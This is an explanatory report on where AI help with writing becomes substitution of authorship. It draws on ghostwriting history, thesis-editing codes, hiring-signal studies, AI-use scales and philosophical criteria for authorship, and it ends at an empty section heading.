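# Where AI assistance with writing ends and substitution of authorship begins

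## What does it mean to be the author of a text someone helped with?

A text's author is the person whom readers credit with it and expect to answer for it, though people disagree about whether one person has to fill both roles. Writers have always had help from friends who read their drafts and editors who correct them, and some famous people put their names on books that somebody else wrote. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, software has offered almost anyone the same range of help, from correcting a comma to writing a whole essay. At some point in that range, the person named on the text may stop being its author in the sense that matters to its readers. Universities, journals, publishers and courts have all had to decide where that point is, and they have not all agreed.

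Suppose two people each write a rough page arguing that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Each asks an AI assistant to make the page clearer and better organised, reads the result, agrees with it and puts their name at the top. One is a city official, who sends the page to the head of the transport department as a memo. The other is a student, who hands it in as a take-home exam essay for a course on argumentative writing. Even if the two pages match word for word, the official has probably done nothing wrong, while the student may have cheated.

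The difference arises because each reader uses the name at the top for a different purpose. It can't be explained by the wording or by how the two pages were produced.

### What a name on a text is for

A name on a text gives that person credit, which they can put on a CV. It also makes them responsible for what the text says. If the traffic figures in a memo turn out to be wrong, the department head knows whom to call. The name also makes the text evidence of what the person believes or can do. Someone reading a reference letter wants to know what the referee really thinks of the candidate, and a teacher marking an essay wants to know whether the student can build an argument.

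The department head mostly needs sound advice and a person who will stand behind it. The examiner has little use for the page itself, since no city will set a congestion charge based on it, and reads it to learn about the student. If software did the organising, the examiner learns much less about whether the student can organise, even if the student sincerely accepts responsibility for every sentence.

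Offices, like schools, sometimes use writing as evidence of how well someone writes. If the department head also uses memos to decide whom to promote into a writing job, the official's polished memo is more like the student's work. Job applications are used as evidence in the same way, and economists have measured how they changed.

Freelancers on Freelancer.com, a large online labour platform, apply for each job with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely proposals for coding jobs fitted the job posts, and used click data to measure how long workers spent on them. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it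 took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. The economist Michael Spence had described this mechanism in 1973, arguing that a signal is informative when able people find it easier to send than less able people do. After language models arrived, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted successful work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that writes the proposal at a click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals that workers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which were which, so people who still did their own writing lost some of the benefit. Employers relied instead on reputation scores from past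 jobs, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

The loss of this evidence is much better established than the damage it does to hiring. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no changes in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch, though they treat that result as preliminary.

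In the rest of this report, a *relying party* is anyone who relies on the author's name, such as a teacher, an editor, an employer or an ordinary reader. *Assistance* is help that leaves the named person the author by the standard that applies to the text. *Substitution* is help that does the part of the work the named person is supposed to have done. By these definitions, the same AI edit can be assistance in the memo and substitution in the essay.

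A *binding rule* is a rule on outside help that the writer is subject to by enrolment, contract, professional code or law. Breaking one is different from substitution, although the two often occur together. If an exam bans spell-checkers, a student who uses one breaks the rule but doesn't hand over any of the work being tested, unless the exam tests spelling. A student whose course has no rule on outside help can have software write a whole essay without breaking one, but the teacher will still learn nothing about the student from the essay.

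### How people judged human help

Political speeches are the easy case, since few people seem to mind that presidents use ghostwriters. Every US president since Calvin Coolidge has kept them on the White House staff, according to IBPA's *Understanding the new era of ghostwriting*. Ted Sorensen, who drafted speeches for John F. Kennedy, denied being their author. The Justice's *The wisdom and wit of Ted Sorenson* (2009) reports that he told an audience "The author is the man who stood behind it" and said he had only put Kennedy's thoughts into words.

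Counting sentences gives a different answer. The journalist Richard Tofel, whose analysis appears in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore (Ted) Sorensen*, credited Kennedy with no more than 14 of the 51 sentences in the 1961 inaugural address, and concluded that if the speech had one author it was Sorensen. NEH's *Theodore C. Sorensen* names Kennedy as chief author and stresses how far the speech distilled his experience and philosophy. These writers could agree on who typed what and still name different authors. A listener in 1961 wanted to know what the new president believed and would do, and Sorensen's answer is good enough for that purpose, though someone studying the prose would want Tofel's.

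Kennedy and Sorensen behaved quite differently over a book. When someone accused Kennedy of using a ghostwriter for *Profiles in Courage*, he fiercely denied it, and Sorensen signed an affidavit that the book was all Kennedy's own work. Sorensen later accepted a substantial share of the proceeds, according to Spartacus Educational. Kennedy had a reason to care, because a work of history with a senator's name on it leads readers to admire his learning, whereas a president's speech is a statement of policy.

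Celebrity memoirs resemble the speeches. Penguin Random House announced Prince Harry's memoir in 2021 without mentioning J.R. Moehringer, who was writing it with him, and Publishers Weekly's *Ghostwriters Come Out of the Shadows* (2021) calls the omission appropriate. The Bookseller's *Release the ghosts* observes that American readers accept that celebrities did not write their own memoirs, but that novels "remain a separate class", and authors and publishers are more reluctant to admit that a novelist had help. This fits the idea that readers buy a memoir for the life it describes and a novel partly for the novelist's talent. Ghostwriting can therefore go undisclosed without deceiving many people, as long as the convention is widely known.

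In medicine, by contrast, readers assume that the academics named on a paper did the work and wrote it up using their own expertise, as the *PLoS Medicine* editors pointed out in *Ghostwriting* (2009). Court documents showed that drug companies had been commissioning manuscripts from writing firms and finding academics to sign them. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) reports that Adriane Fugh-Berman, who studied those documents, concluded that marketing messages in respected journals had almost certainly contributed to millions of women receiving hormone treatment they did not medically need.

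In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review, with three outside scientists listed as its authors, which found that Monsanto's glyphosate herbicide Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit brought out an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested a cheap way to produce another paper, in which the company would do the writing and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, after other works had cited it 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

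The retraction is contested. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions, and Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the journal should reverse the decision. The editor also faulted the review for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed, but most of his concerns were about the unnamed co-writers. A reader weighing a safety review needs to know whether its writers work for the manufacturer, and the names listed on this one gave the wrong impression.

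Scientists do not object to drafting help in itself. Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues (2009), in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, explain that many journals let professional medical writers work on a paper without becoming authors, provided the paper acknowledges their role. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* expresses less concern about bias where the research group keeps control of the data and the final analysis. Senior scientists routinely sign papers that junior colleagues drafted, and Langdon-Neuner (2008), in *Medical Ghost-Writing*, lists final approval of the submitted article as a key criterion of authorship in medical journals. Defenders of AI drafting cite these practices as precedent.

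Critics compare undisclosed AI drafting to ghostwriting. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) asks whether submitting a paper largely drafted by a language model, without clearly disclosing it, is a new form of ghost authorship. It easily qualifies under Langdon-Neuner's definition, which counts any unacknowledged help with the writing as ghostwriting. Gøtzsche and colleagues require a "substantial" contribution, which would exclude light polishing by AI. The comparison with Monsanto is weaker in one respect, because a company's hidden writer has the company's product to protect, while a researcher's chatbot ordinarily has no such stake in the result. Readers may still be mistaken about whose expertise went into the wording.

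### What editors of student theses may do

Editors who work for students faced the problem of the exam essay long before AI, and they wrote rules for it. The Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd), Australia's professional body for editors, published its *Guidelines for editing research theses* (2019) with the support of the country's graduate research council. The guidelines start from the purpose of a thesis, which is to let students demonstrate a capacity for independent research and to test how well they can communicate ideas and arguments in writing.

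Under this code, an editor may proofread and copyedit a thesis. This includes correcting grammar, spelling, punctuation, idiom, tone, terminology and reference format, removing ambiguity and wordiness, and making the connections between sentences, paragraphs and sections clear and logical. An editor may not correct the content, substance or structure, but may point out problems and offer comments or examples to guide the student, who must fix them. The student must get the supervisor's written approval beforehand, review every change, and acknowledge the help in the thesis. Daniels, writing for IPEd's committee on academic editing, says a 2025 update made only minor changes, such as adding a reference to Australia's 2020 law against academic cheating services.

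The same editors can help more when the writer isn't being examined. IPEd's *Academic editing* lists advice on argument and structure among an editor's ordinary services for articles and reports, "although not usually for theses". This is the same distinction as the one between the memo and the exam essay, and the profession first drew it in 2001, before AI was a concern.

A weakness of the thesis code is that, if a thesis tests how well students communicate in writing, an editor who repairs the flow between paragraphs is doing some of what the examiners mean to assess. Editors Canada's *Guidelines for Ethical Editing of Undergraduate Student Texts* (2023) is much stricter. An editor flags errors in an undergraduate's work, even in commas, and leaves the student to correct them. The editor should write "Please clarify this sentence" and avoid "Do you mean X = Y?", which supplies the answer.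 If a student writes that the cat roared by the fire, the editor suggests looking up "roared" in a dictionary.

Editors Canada's *Guidelines for Ethical Editing of Graduate Student Texts* (2023) allows simple corrections of grammar and spelling for graduate students. The aim is work that is "their own, only more polished". Editors may not edit citations at either level, because the university is testing whether students can use a citation style correctly, and editors may help less when more skills are being tested.

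Some universities have since extended their editing rules to software. The University of Birmingham's *Statement on editorial help for postgraduate research theses* forbids students to have a ghostwriter or generative AI write all or part of a thesis. In New Zealand, the University of Canterbury's *Thesis Proofreading and Editing Guidelines* (2025) treats AI tools as third-party assistance, which the student must acknowledge. Canterbury is more permissive than Birmingham. It bars students from presenting AI-generated content as their own original work unless they have reviewed and adapted it. One of its sample acknowledgements describes a student who had ChatGPT improve the academic tone and language of an entire chapter, then modified the output.

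### What a language model does with a draft

ChatGPT and similar assistants run on large language models. Developers train these models on an enormous body of text to predict how text continues, then train them further to follow instructions. The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, compares the result to a radically more powerful version of a phone's autocomplete. The model generates a reply to the user's prompt piece by piece, basing each piece on the prompt and the reply so far.

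A language model edits and writes in the same way, by generating text from a prompt. When a user asks for an essay on congestion charges, the prompt contains little more than a topic, so the model supplies nearly all the arguments, their order and the wording. When a user pastes in a draft and asks for corrections, the model generates a new version that mostly follows the draft. How closely it follows depends largely on the instruction. A model asked to fix the spelling will usually change nothing else, but one asked to "make this better" may reorder the points, introduce a new example, or make a claim somewhat stronger.

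A thesis editor typically marks each change so that the student can accept or reject it. An assistant in an ordinary chat window often returns a clean copy, so a user who wants to know what changed has to compare the versions or ask. Many people barely revise what they get. Cui and colleagues found that workers on Freelancer.com submitted most of the AI-written proposals with little or no editing. A student can also ask the assistant to list the errors in a draft without correcting them, which is roughly the help that Editors Canada lets a human editor give an undergraduate.

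## What kinds of AI help lie between spell-check and a finished text?

People who ask AI for help with writing at work usually have some text already. In a study summarised by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of the writing messages were requests to edit, critique or summarise existing text. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the examples of cutting 1,000 words to 800 and translating a text into Farsi. Editing makes up almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft's workplace assistant, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Requests for whole drafts are common too. In an experiment on story writing, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that 38% of requests were for edits and 30% for complete stories, while only 3% concerned spelling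 or grammar.

People usually place these kinds of help on a line from spell-check to a finished text. With each kind, the software does a different part of the work.

### Correcting and rewording

When software corrects spelling and grammar, it finds the errors and supplies the standard form, and the writer makes every other decision. A traditional spell-checker can do little else. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that a language model asked to correct grammar often mixes necessary fixes with changes that are only a matter of taste.

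Even an AI edit meant only to fix grammar can change what a text claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to edit only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the new sentence contradicted itself. When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models still removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns, and with them much of the first person.

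These results probably overstate the problem for a careful user today. The researchers also gave the models an expert's comments on each essay, including its claims and evidence. Those comments may have prompted some of the rewriting, although the emotional tone shifted more without them. All three models were their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and the best current models may follow a narrow instruction more closely.

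When an AI polishes sentences, it chooses the words and rhythm, while the writer still decides what each sentence should say and where it goes. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, holds that an edit is no longer polishing once it starts to rearrange ideas, for instance by reordering paragraphs or merging two arguments.

AI translation replaces every word, but the writer has already settled the argument, the evidence and their order in another language. The writer may not be able to check the result, though. A researcher with weak English can't easily tell whether "may cause" has become "causes".

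Paraphrasing also replaces the wording but, when it works, keeps the points. A system that condenses 1,000 words to 800 also decides what the reader can do without, and qualifications are often the easiest thing to cut.

### Help with the argument

An assistant that gives feedback without rewriting finds problems and leaves the writer to solve them. But feedback can easily end up supplying the answer. "Your second point needs a reason" leaves the writer to think of one, while "you could say that the buses would run faster" does some of the writer's work. Editors Canada's rules for undergraduate work also guard against supplying answers this way.

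An AI-written outline sets which points a text includes and in what order, and leaves the sentences to the writer. Leaving those choices to the AI matters little in a lab report, where the order is standard, but in an argumentative essay the order can be a good part of the argument.

When an AI system finds sources, the writer still chooses which to read, trust and cite, but only from what the search returned. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics. The papers that a classifier marked as AI-assisted cited more works, on a wider range of topics, than other recent papers. The researchers caution that some of the extra citations may have little to do with the argument. Evidence that the search missed is now a bigger worry than invented references. Early chatbots often made up references, but Xexéo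 reports that by 2026 almost all of ChatGPT's were correct.

When AI supplies ideas or arguments, it takes over part of the decision about what to claim. The writer still selects among the suggestions, develops them and finds the words. Xexéo puts this use at the top of his scale of purposes, above writing new prose, because AI may have shaped a work's concepts "even if a human rewrites every sentence". Feng and colleagues treat AI that only transforms language as a writing tool, like an editorial service, but concede that heavy use for ideas and literature synthesis blurs that boundary.

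### Drafting

A writer who gives the system notes and asks for a draft has decided on the main claims. The system supplies the sentences, the emphasis and the connections between the notes. Those connections can themselves be claims. If the notes list "fewer cars" and "more cyclists", and the draft says that fewer cars led to more cyclists, the system has added a causal claim.

A person who writes a one-line prompt decides the topic, perhaps the conclusion, and whether to use the result. If the prompt doesn't give a conclusion, the model may not reach one. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 69% higher among people who had the model generate much of the text than among people who wrote without AI.

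A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works towards it with little supervision, taking many steps such as searching the web, writing a file and uploading it. Agents can now complete entire course assignments, according to *AI Policy Frameworks and the AI Assessment Scale*, a guide for college teachers. A student who gets an essay from a chatbot has to copy it across, and so has a chance to read it before handing it in. If an agent also submits the essay, the student may never see it.

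### One paragraph under five kinds of help

The following is an illustration, with invented text and invented edits. The student who wants a congestion charge has written a paragraph of exactly 100 words, which makes six claims, one to a sentence:

> I think that the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Their are to many cars on the main roads and the buses get stuck, so people who take the bus are late for work. If driving in cost five pounds, some people would leave the car at home and the buses would move faster. The city could then spend the money it recieves on running more buses. People who work nights should not have to pay, because there is no bus for them to catch when there shift finishes. That exception would keep the charge fair for everyone.

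Spelling and grammar correction changes four words: "Their", "to" before "many", "recieves", and "there" before "shift". It leaves the claims alone.

Polishing the corrected version might cut "I think that" and replace "get stuck" with "crawl", "some people" with "many people", "not have to pay" with "be exempt", and "the money it receives" with "the proceeds". These edits would remove 13 of the student's words and change one claim, since the student predicted only that *some* people would leave the car at home.

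Paraphrase and condensing could produce this:

> A council toll on drivers entering town makes sense. Excess traffic clogs major routes and delays public transport, so passengers get to work late. A £5 toll will lead some drivers to travel another way, which will speed up public transport. The revenue can fund more services. Night workers should be exempt, since public transport has stopped by the time they finish. With this exemption, the toll is fair to everyone.

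Not one word of the original survives. All six claims do, give or take the difference between buses and public transport.

Now suppose the student asks for a stronger argument instead. The assistant suggests dropping the charge and reserving a lane of each main road for buses. It adds that buses would then pass the queue however many people drove, that paint costs less than cameras, that a lane is quicker to set up, that a flat charge falls hardest on the low-paid, and that a lane needs no exceptions. The student closes the chat and writes 100 new words without copying any of the assistant's wording, but all six points they make came from the assistant.

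Another student has no paragraph and asks the assistant for 100 words making six points on why the city should charge drivers. The assistant writes every word and supplies five of the six claims, because the prompt contained only one.

| Kind of help | Words the AI changed or wrote | Claims the AI changed or supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | 4 of 100 | 0 of 6 |
| Sentence polishing | 13 of 100 | 1 of 6 |
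| Paraphrase and condensing | 100 of 100 | 0 of 6 |
| Supplying an argument | 0 of 100 | 6 of 6 |
| Drafting from a one-line prompt | 100 of 100 | 5 of 6 |

Ranking these kinds of help by how many words the AI contributes gives a different order from ranking them by how many claims it contributes. Supplying an argument ranks below spell-check by words but above everything else by claims. The right ranking depends on what the person relying on the text wants to know. AI paraphrasing most undermines a language teacher's test of whether a student can write a clear English sentence, while an AI-supplied argument most undermines a test of whether the student can build an argument.

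### Why a percentage of AI text misleads

A figure such as "40% AI" usually refers to the share of words that came from AI. In the illustration, it would be 100% both for the student who thought of everything and had AI paraphrase it and for the student who typed one line. It would be 0% for the student who borrowed the whole argument, lower than for the student who fixed four spelling mistakes.

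Real essays show the same pattern. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays by students who had access to ChatGPT, includes 26 with no AI-generated words. Some of these students may have taken ideas or information from ChatGPT and others may not have used it, but the word count cannot distinguish them. Other essays were mostly ChatGPT's text, but many of these students had first written their own draft, then asked ChatGPT to rewrite it and pasted the new version over the old.

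The percentage of a text that AI generated carries some information. Abdulhai and colleagues grouped their essay writers partly by whether AI had generated less than 40% of the text, and the essays below that threshold resembled the unaided ones in content and voice. This evidence is weakened because the group appears to include a dozen people who refused to use the model. Even so, essays in this group cited expert opinion, which people writing without AI rarely did, so some of the model's ways of arguing probably carried over into them without its sentences.

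Researchers have tried to measure ideas as well as words, which is why *CoCo Matrix* (2024) sorts co-writing systems on two dimensions. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask which decisions the writer made.

### Scales of AI involvement

Some booksellers use just two classes, AI-generated and AI-assisted. Schools and researchers have wanted finer ones, and several groups have published numbered scales.

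The best known is the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and two colleagues introduced in 2023 so that teachers could tell students how much AI an assignment allows. It exists in more than thirty languages, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026). Its levels originally ran as follows, as Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, set them out:

1. No AI.
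2. AI helps with ideas and structure, but no AI content may appear in the final submission.
3. AI edits the student's work but adds no new content, and the student attaches the unedited original.
4. AI completes parts of the task, and the student evaluates what it produced.
5. Full AI, with no need to say which content is AI-generated.

This version orders assignments by how much AI use the teacher permits. It ranks borrowing ideas from AI below borrowing wording, and evidently doesn't count an AI-suggested thesis as "AI content" if the student writes it up. The editing level was also broad enough to cover anything from spell-checking to a complete revision of the content, as *Comprehensive AI Assessment Framework* (2024) pointed out.

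Perkins and colleagues dropped the editing level in 2024 because they had concluded that limiting students to surface improvements was neither practical nor good teaching. The second version, described in *The AI Assessment Scale* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2024), allows AI help with ideas, drafting, feedback and refinement, all at level 3. Institutions interpret that level differently. The University of Stirling's *AIAS Level 3* tells students that they may use AI to draft text, while a sample level 3 assignment in *AI Policy Frameworks and the AI Assessment Scale* tells them to write the first draft themselves. Perkins and colleagues encourage schools to adapt the scale, but a student who moves between two such courses learns little from the level number about what AI help is allowed.

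Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, accepts that some of the ambiguity is the fault of the scale's authors, and rejects the idea that AI use can be "neatly constrained to various levels". A 2026 revision keeps the five names but treats them as kinds of task instead of degrees of permission. The levels also describe assignments rather than essays, as *Structuring Transparency* explains, so "Level 3" on an assignment sheet doesn't show what a particular student did.

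*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a label that creators put on finished work of any kind, from emails to video games. Its scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation, has a zero for no AI and five levels above it: automation, brainstorming, moderate AI, major AI and full AI. Goumiri and colleagues order the levels by how much the machine contributes, and argue that the risks of error, bias and lost human agency rise with each one.

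Their examples make that hard to accept for text. A writer who gets an outline or a concept from a chatbot is at level 2, while one who asks a language model to "lightly edit this paragraph for spelling, grammar, clarity and conciseness" is at level 3. The light edit doesn't seem to take more agency from the writer than the borrowed concept does. Grammar correction is also hard to place, since it counts as level 1 with a tool like Grammarly and level 3 with a language model. If the model reverses the writer's conclusion, as Claude Haiku nearly did, the result arguably belongs at level 4, which covers AI that substantially changes the meaning. A document copied from a language model stays at level 5, the top of the scale, however much the writer edits it afterwards.

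The University of Kentucky's *Student GAI Use Scale* (2025) orders its levels by the student's role. A "primary creator", one step below a "sole author", generates all the core ideas as well as the prose and structure. So a student who takes a thesis from AI isn't a primary creator, even if they write every word.

Other proposals do not use a single scale. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from a trade body for academic publishers, lists nine kinds of use, including language correction, drafting, translation and finding references, but does not rank them. It has no class for suggesting a paper's argument, presumably because it excludes AI use in the research itself.

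Xexéo rates a text on six things: how far AI changed its form, how the text came into being, who reviewed it, why the writer used AI, who controlled the process, and whether anyone can reconstruct that process. He rates his own article as restructured throughout, generated in conversation with AI, and shaped by AI at the level of concepts, but guided and fully reviewed by a human. These ratings are much more informative than a percentage, but they are also demanding for a writer to use, since they allow 18,750 combinations. Xexéo admits that people may tire of rating texts this way or do it inconsistently, and suggests using only the first three ratings for a short classroom essay.

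### How small requests add up

People seldom stop at one request, though scales and ratings tend to assume that a text gets one kind of help. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students' editing prompts often came in long runs, as a student reworked a single passage. Students made requests that all sound like polishing, such as to make a sentence better, to make a passage "shorter and more concise", or to avoid the word "improved".

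Each request revises the text from the previous reply, and the model can replace the writer's remaining words as readily as its own. If each request replaces a random fifth of the words on the page, about a third of the writer's words are left after five requests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and about a tenth after ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The text is then about nine-tenths AI wording, even though the writer never asked the AI for a draft.

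Claims can change in the same way. In the same logs, a student gave ChatGPT a line about attending monthly meetings at a library and asked it to "make this longer with better words". Expanding a single fact requires more material, which the model will add if the student doesn't supply it.

A writer can also stay in charge while making a long series of requests. *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* lists the ten steps Cable took to produce a blog post for the University of Kent, most of them involving ChatGPT. Cable wrote the first draft by hand, had ChatGPT transcribe it without changes, approved or refused each copy-edit, and asked twice for criticism of the argument before revising the text in a word processor. ChatGPT rewrote only occasional sentences that Cable found unclear.

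A teacher or editor would learn more by comparing the first draft with the last than by counting requests, which would not distinguish Cable from a student who accepted every suggestion. A rule that permits "light editing" would not distinguish them either, because it permits each request but doesn't settle whether forty in a row are allowed.

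## Can authorship be settled by who contributed what?

The most direct way to decide whether someone is still the author of a text is to ask what they contributed. People who ask this are applying one of two tests, and they often switch between them. Under the *contribution criterion*, the named person is the author if they supplied enough of what matters in the text. Under the *provenance criterion*, the parts that matter must have come from that person. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Romantic idea of the author as "the sole creator or originator of the text", which tied authorship to the writer's own labour and to the originality of the result. The two tests give the same answer for a poet who writes alone.

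The contribution and provenance criteria can give different answers when a machine produces the raw material. Suppose a newspaper columnist asks an AI for sixty arguments about congestion charges, recognises that fifty-nine are stale or wrong, and has the AI write up the one excellent argument left. Recognising it took knowledge and taste, and nobody would have read it without the columnist, which may well be enough of a contribution. But the columnist fails the provenance criterion completely, because the argument, the evidence and the sentences all came from the machine.

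Neither criterion is much use without some view of which parts of a text matter. The philosopher Tim Räz has tried to include such a view in a definition.

### Räz's definition of an author

Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, starts from the idea that the author is the person who wrote the text down. But Dostoevsky is the author of novels he dictated, and copying out the Bible doesn't make someone its author, so writing a text down is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorship. Räz then proposes that the author is the person who created the *relevant aspects* of the text, which depend on the kind of text and the context. For example, readers don't expect a poet who writes a sonnet to have invented the sonnet form. Finally, he replaces "created" with "produced", because creating may require a mind, and adds that merely reproducing the relevant aspects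 doesn't count.

A language model can be an author under this definition. Räz accepts that because he wants a weak notion of authorship that covers people and machines and carries no moral or legal status. Relevance is the part of the definition that helps in deciding whether a *person* has stopped being the author. For instance, the page's organisation is a relevant aspect of the student's exam essay but hardly one of the official's memo.

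Räz concedes that relevance "does a lot of work" in his definition, and he gives no procedure for finding the relevant aspects of a particular text beyond pointing to social norms. He allows several people to be the author together, each producing different aspects. If a person produced some of the relevant aspects and an AI produced the others, the definition presumably makes the pair the author, but it doesn't settle whether the person may sign alone.

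### A letter dictated to an AI

David M. Ewalt (2026), an editor at Scientific American, begins *The ghost in the machine*, his letter introducing the magazine's March issue, by confessing that an AI wrote it. He had talked through his points aloud, and the AI transcribed and assembled them into a structured letter. He signed it alone and told readers why: "It provided the form; I provided the soul." He wonders whether anyone would be as offended if he had explained what he wanted to an intern and asked for a draft.

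Ewalt also maintains that the AI created no new ideas, but one passage is hard to reconcile with that claim. After the first draft, the AI asked whether he wanted to include a figure on the growth of AI use in research. He agreed, and the letter now cites a Wiley study in which AI use among researchers rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. He then had the AI write the paragraph explaining how the figure came to be included. The AI proposed the content of those few sentences and wrote them, while Ewalt agreed to the suggestion and asked for the explanation.

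Did Ewalt write the letter? He came up with nearly all the ideas. The wording is a mixture of his speech and the AI's revisions, and the arrangement is mostly the AI's. He made the final decision on everything. Each of these contributions has defenders who say it is what makes someone an author.

### Having the idea

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, give an example that strongly supports judging authorship by who contributed the ideas. One student types every word of an essay, but an AI proposed its central thesis and restructured its key paragraphs. Another student dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist. Most people would probably feel that the second student has the better claim to authorship. By the same reasoning, Ewalt wrote his letter, apart from the borrowed statistic.

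Researchers often judge authorship of their own work by who contributed what. In *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a workshop on AI in collaborative work, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI asked to "clean up" notes may restructure the argument and shift the credit for its key ideas. They used Claude and Grammarly to refine the proposal's language and streamline its structure, but they claim full authorship because they planned it and chose its themes without AI.

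Having the idea can't be enough in general, though. If you suggest a novel about a captain hunting a white whale and your friend writes it, the novel is your friend's. Most of what people value in a novel is created after someone has the idea for it.

### Controlling the wording

The best argument for counting wording as a contribution to authorship is that it contains many small ideas. *Writing is thinking*, a Substack essay, calls prose "a record of decisions". A transition between paragraphs implies that someone made an inference, and an example implies that someone chose it over others. Readers give the writer credit on that basis, assuming that the writer noticed the obvious objection and could give reasons if asked. When a model supplied the transitions, the person named as author may never have made the inferences.

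Even light polishing can cause this problem. In *An author's approval has a history*, a post on the Journal of Medical Ethics blog, Kato (2026) describes using AI to improve academic papers in English, which is not Kato's first language, and finding that it sometimes made the writing better but weakened the argument. Who controlled the expression also matters in US copyright law, though for different reasons.

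But a person can choose every word and still leave the important work to someone else, like the student who took all six points from an assistant and put them into 100 new words. If someone else translates a researcher's paper into English, the researcher may have chosen none of the English words but is still plainly the author.

### Selecting and arranging

A photographer may take four hundred pictures and publish one, and people rightly consider the choice part of the art. The columnist with sixty arguments did something similar. Selection is also becoming a larger part of a skilled writer's work, because a model can produce plausible material faster than anyone can read it.

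But choosing and arranging is traditionally an editor's job. A letter in Scientific American's *Readers respond to the March 2026 issue* (2026) answers Ewalt with the example of Maxwell Perkins, who drastically reshaped the works of the novelist Thomas Wolfe. Readers still call Perkins the editor and Wolfe the author. The comparison helps Ewalt, whose AI did some of what Perkins did, but it weakens the columnist's case. Someone who reads sixty submissions by human writers and prints the best of them is a magazine editor, and it isn't obvious why the same job should count as authorship when a machine wrote the submissions.

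### Directing and checking

People who write with AI are often compared to film directors. A director may never touch a camera or write a line of dialogue, but still gets the credit for supplying the vision, making the decisions and taking responsibility for the result. By analogy, a researcher who sets the question, steers the work, verifies every claim and answers for the paper has made a substantial contribution even if AI wrote 99% of the text.

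In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) make a formal argument from two cases. Professor Smith gives a postdoc a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. The postdoc drafts the paper, Smith criticises it, the postdoc revises it, and Smith checks the argument and references and signs as senior author. Under the criteria that most medical journals use, Smith is an author without having written a word. Professor Jones does the same things with a language model. Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Smith is an author, so is Jones, because the two professors' contributions are identical.

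One can avoid this conclusion by denying that Smith is an author, but that would also rule out many senior scientists and people who collected or interpreted data without writing anything. Hurshman and colleagues are right that this is a serious drawback. They limit their argument to research, and accept that using a language model may conflict more deeply with authorship in poetry and literary prose, where finding the words is a large part of the work.

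The argument shows that Jones is *an* author. Smith's paper names Charlie first, so readers know that someone else drafted it, while Jones's paper names only Jones. Jones therefore gets more credit than Smith for the same work. Hurshman and colleagues notice this and think it is a practical reason to list the model as an author. The film comparison has the same gap, since a film credits its screenwriter separately and nobody assumes that the director wrote the script.

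Checking a text is, on its own, a much weaker claim to authorship. Jones also supplied the thesis, the structure and the key citations. Without those, Jones would resemble a fact-checker, who may verify every sentence in an article without being its author. Imteyaz and colleagues describe workers who "prompted, reviewed, and accepted" a text without the kind of authorship that could survive scrutiny. People also miss errors when they check. Ewalt's letter includes the claim that AI tools "are improving at a logarithmic pace", which would mean that their progress is slowing. He approved the word, but readers can't tell whether he or the AI introduced it.

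If authorship required only a large enough contribution, AI systems would often qualify. According to Practical Ethics (2024), an Oxford blog, researchers already ask them to raise objections to a planned argument and then rebut those objections, work that would earn a person co-authorship in some contexts. Journals that refuse to list a chatbot as an author therefore need a reason other than the size of its contribution.

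### Tracing where an idea came from

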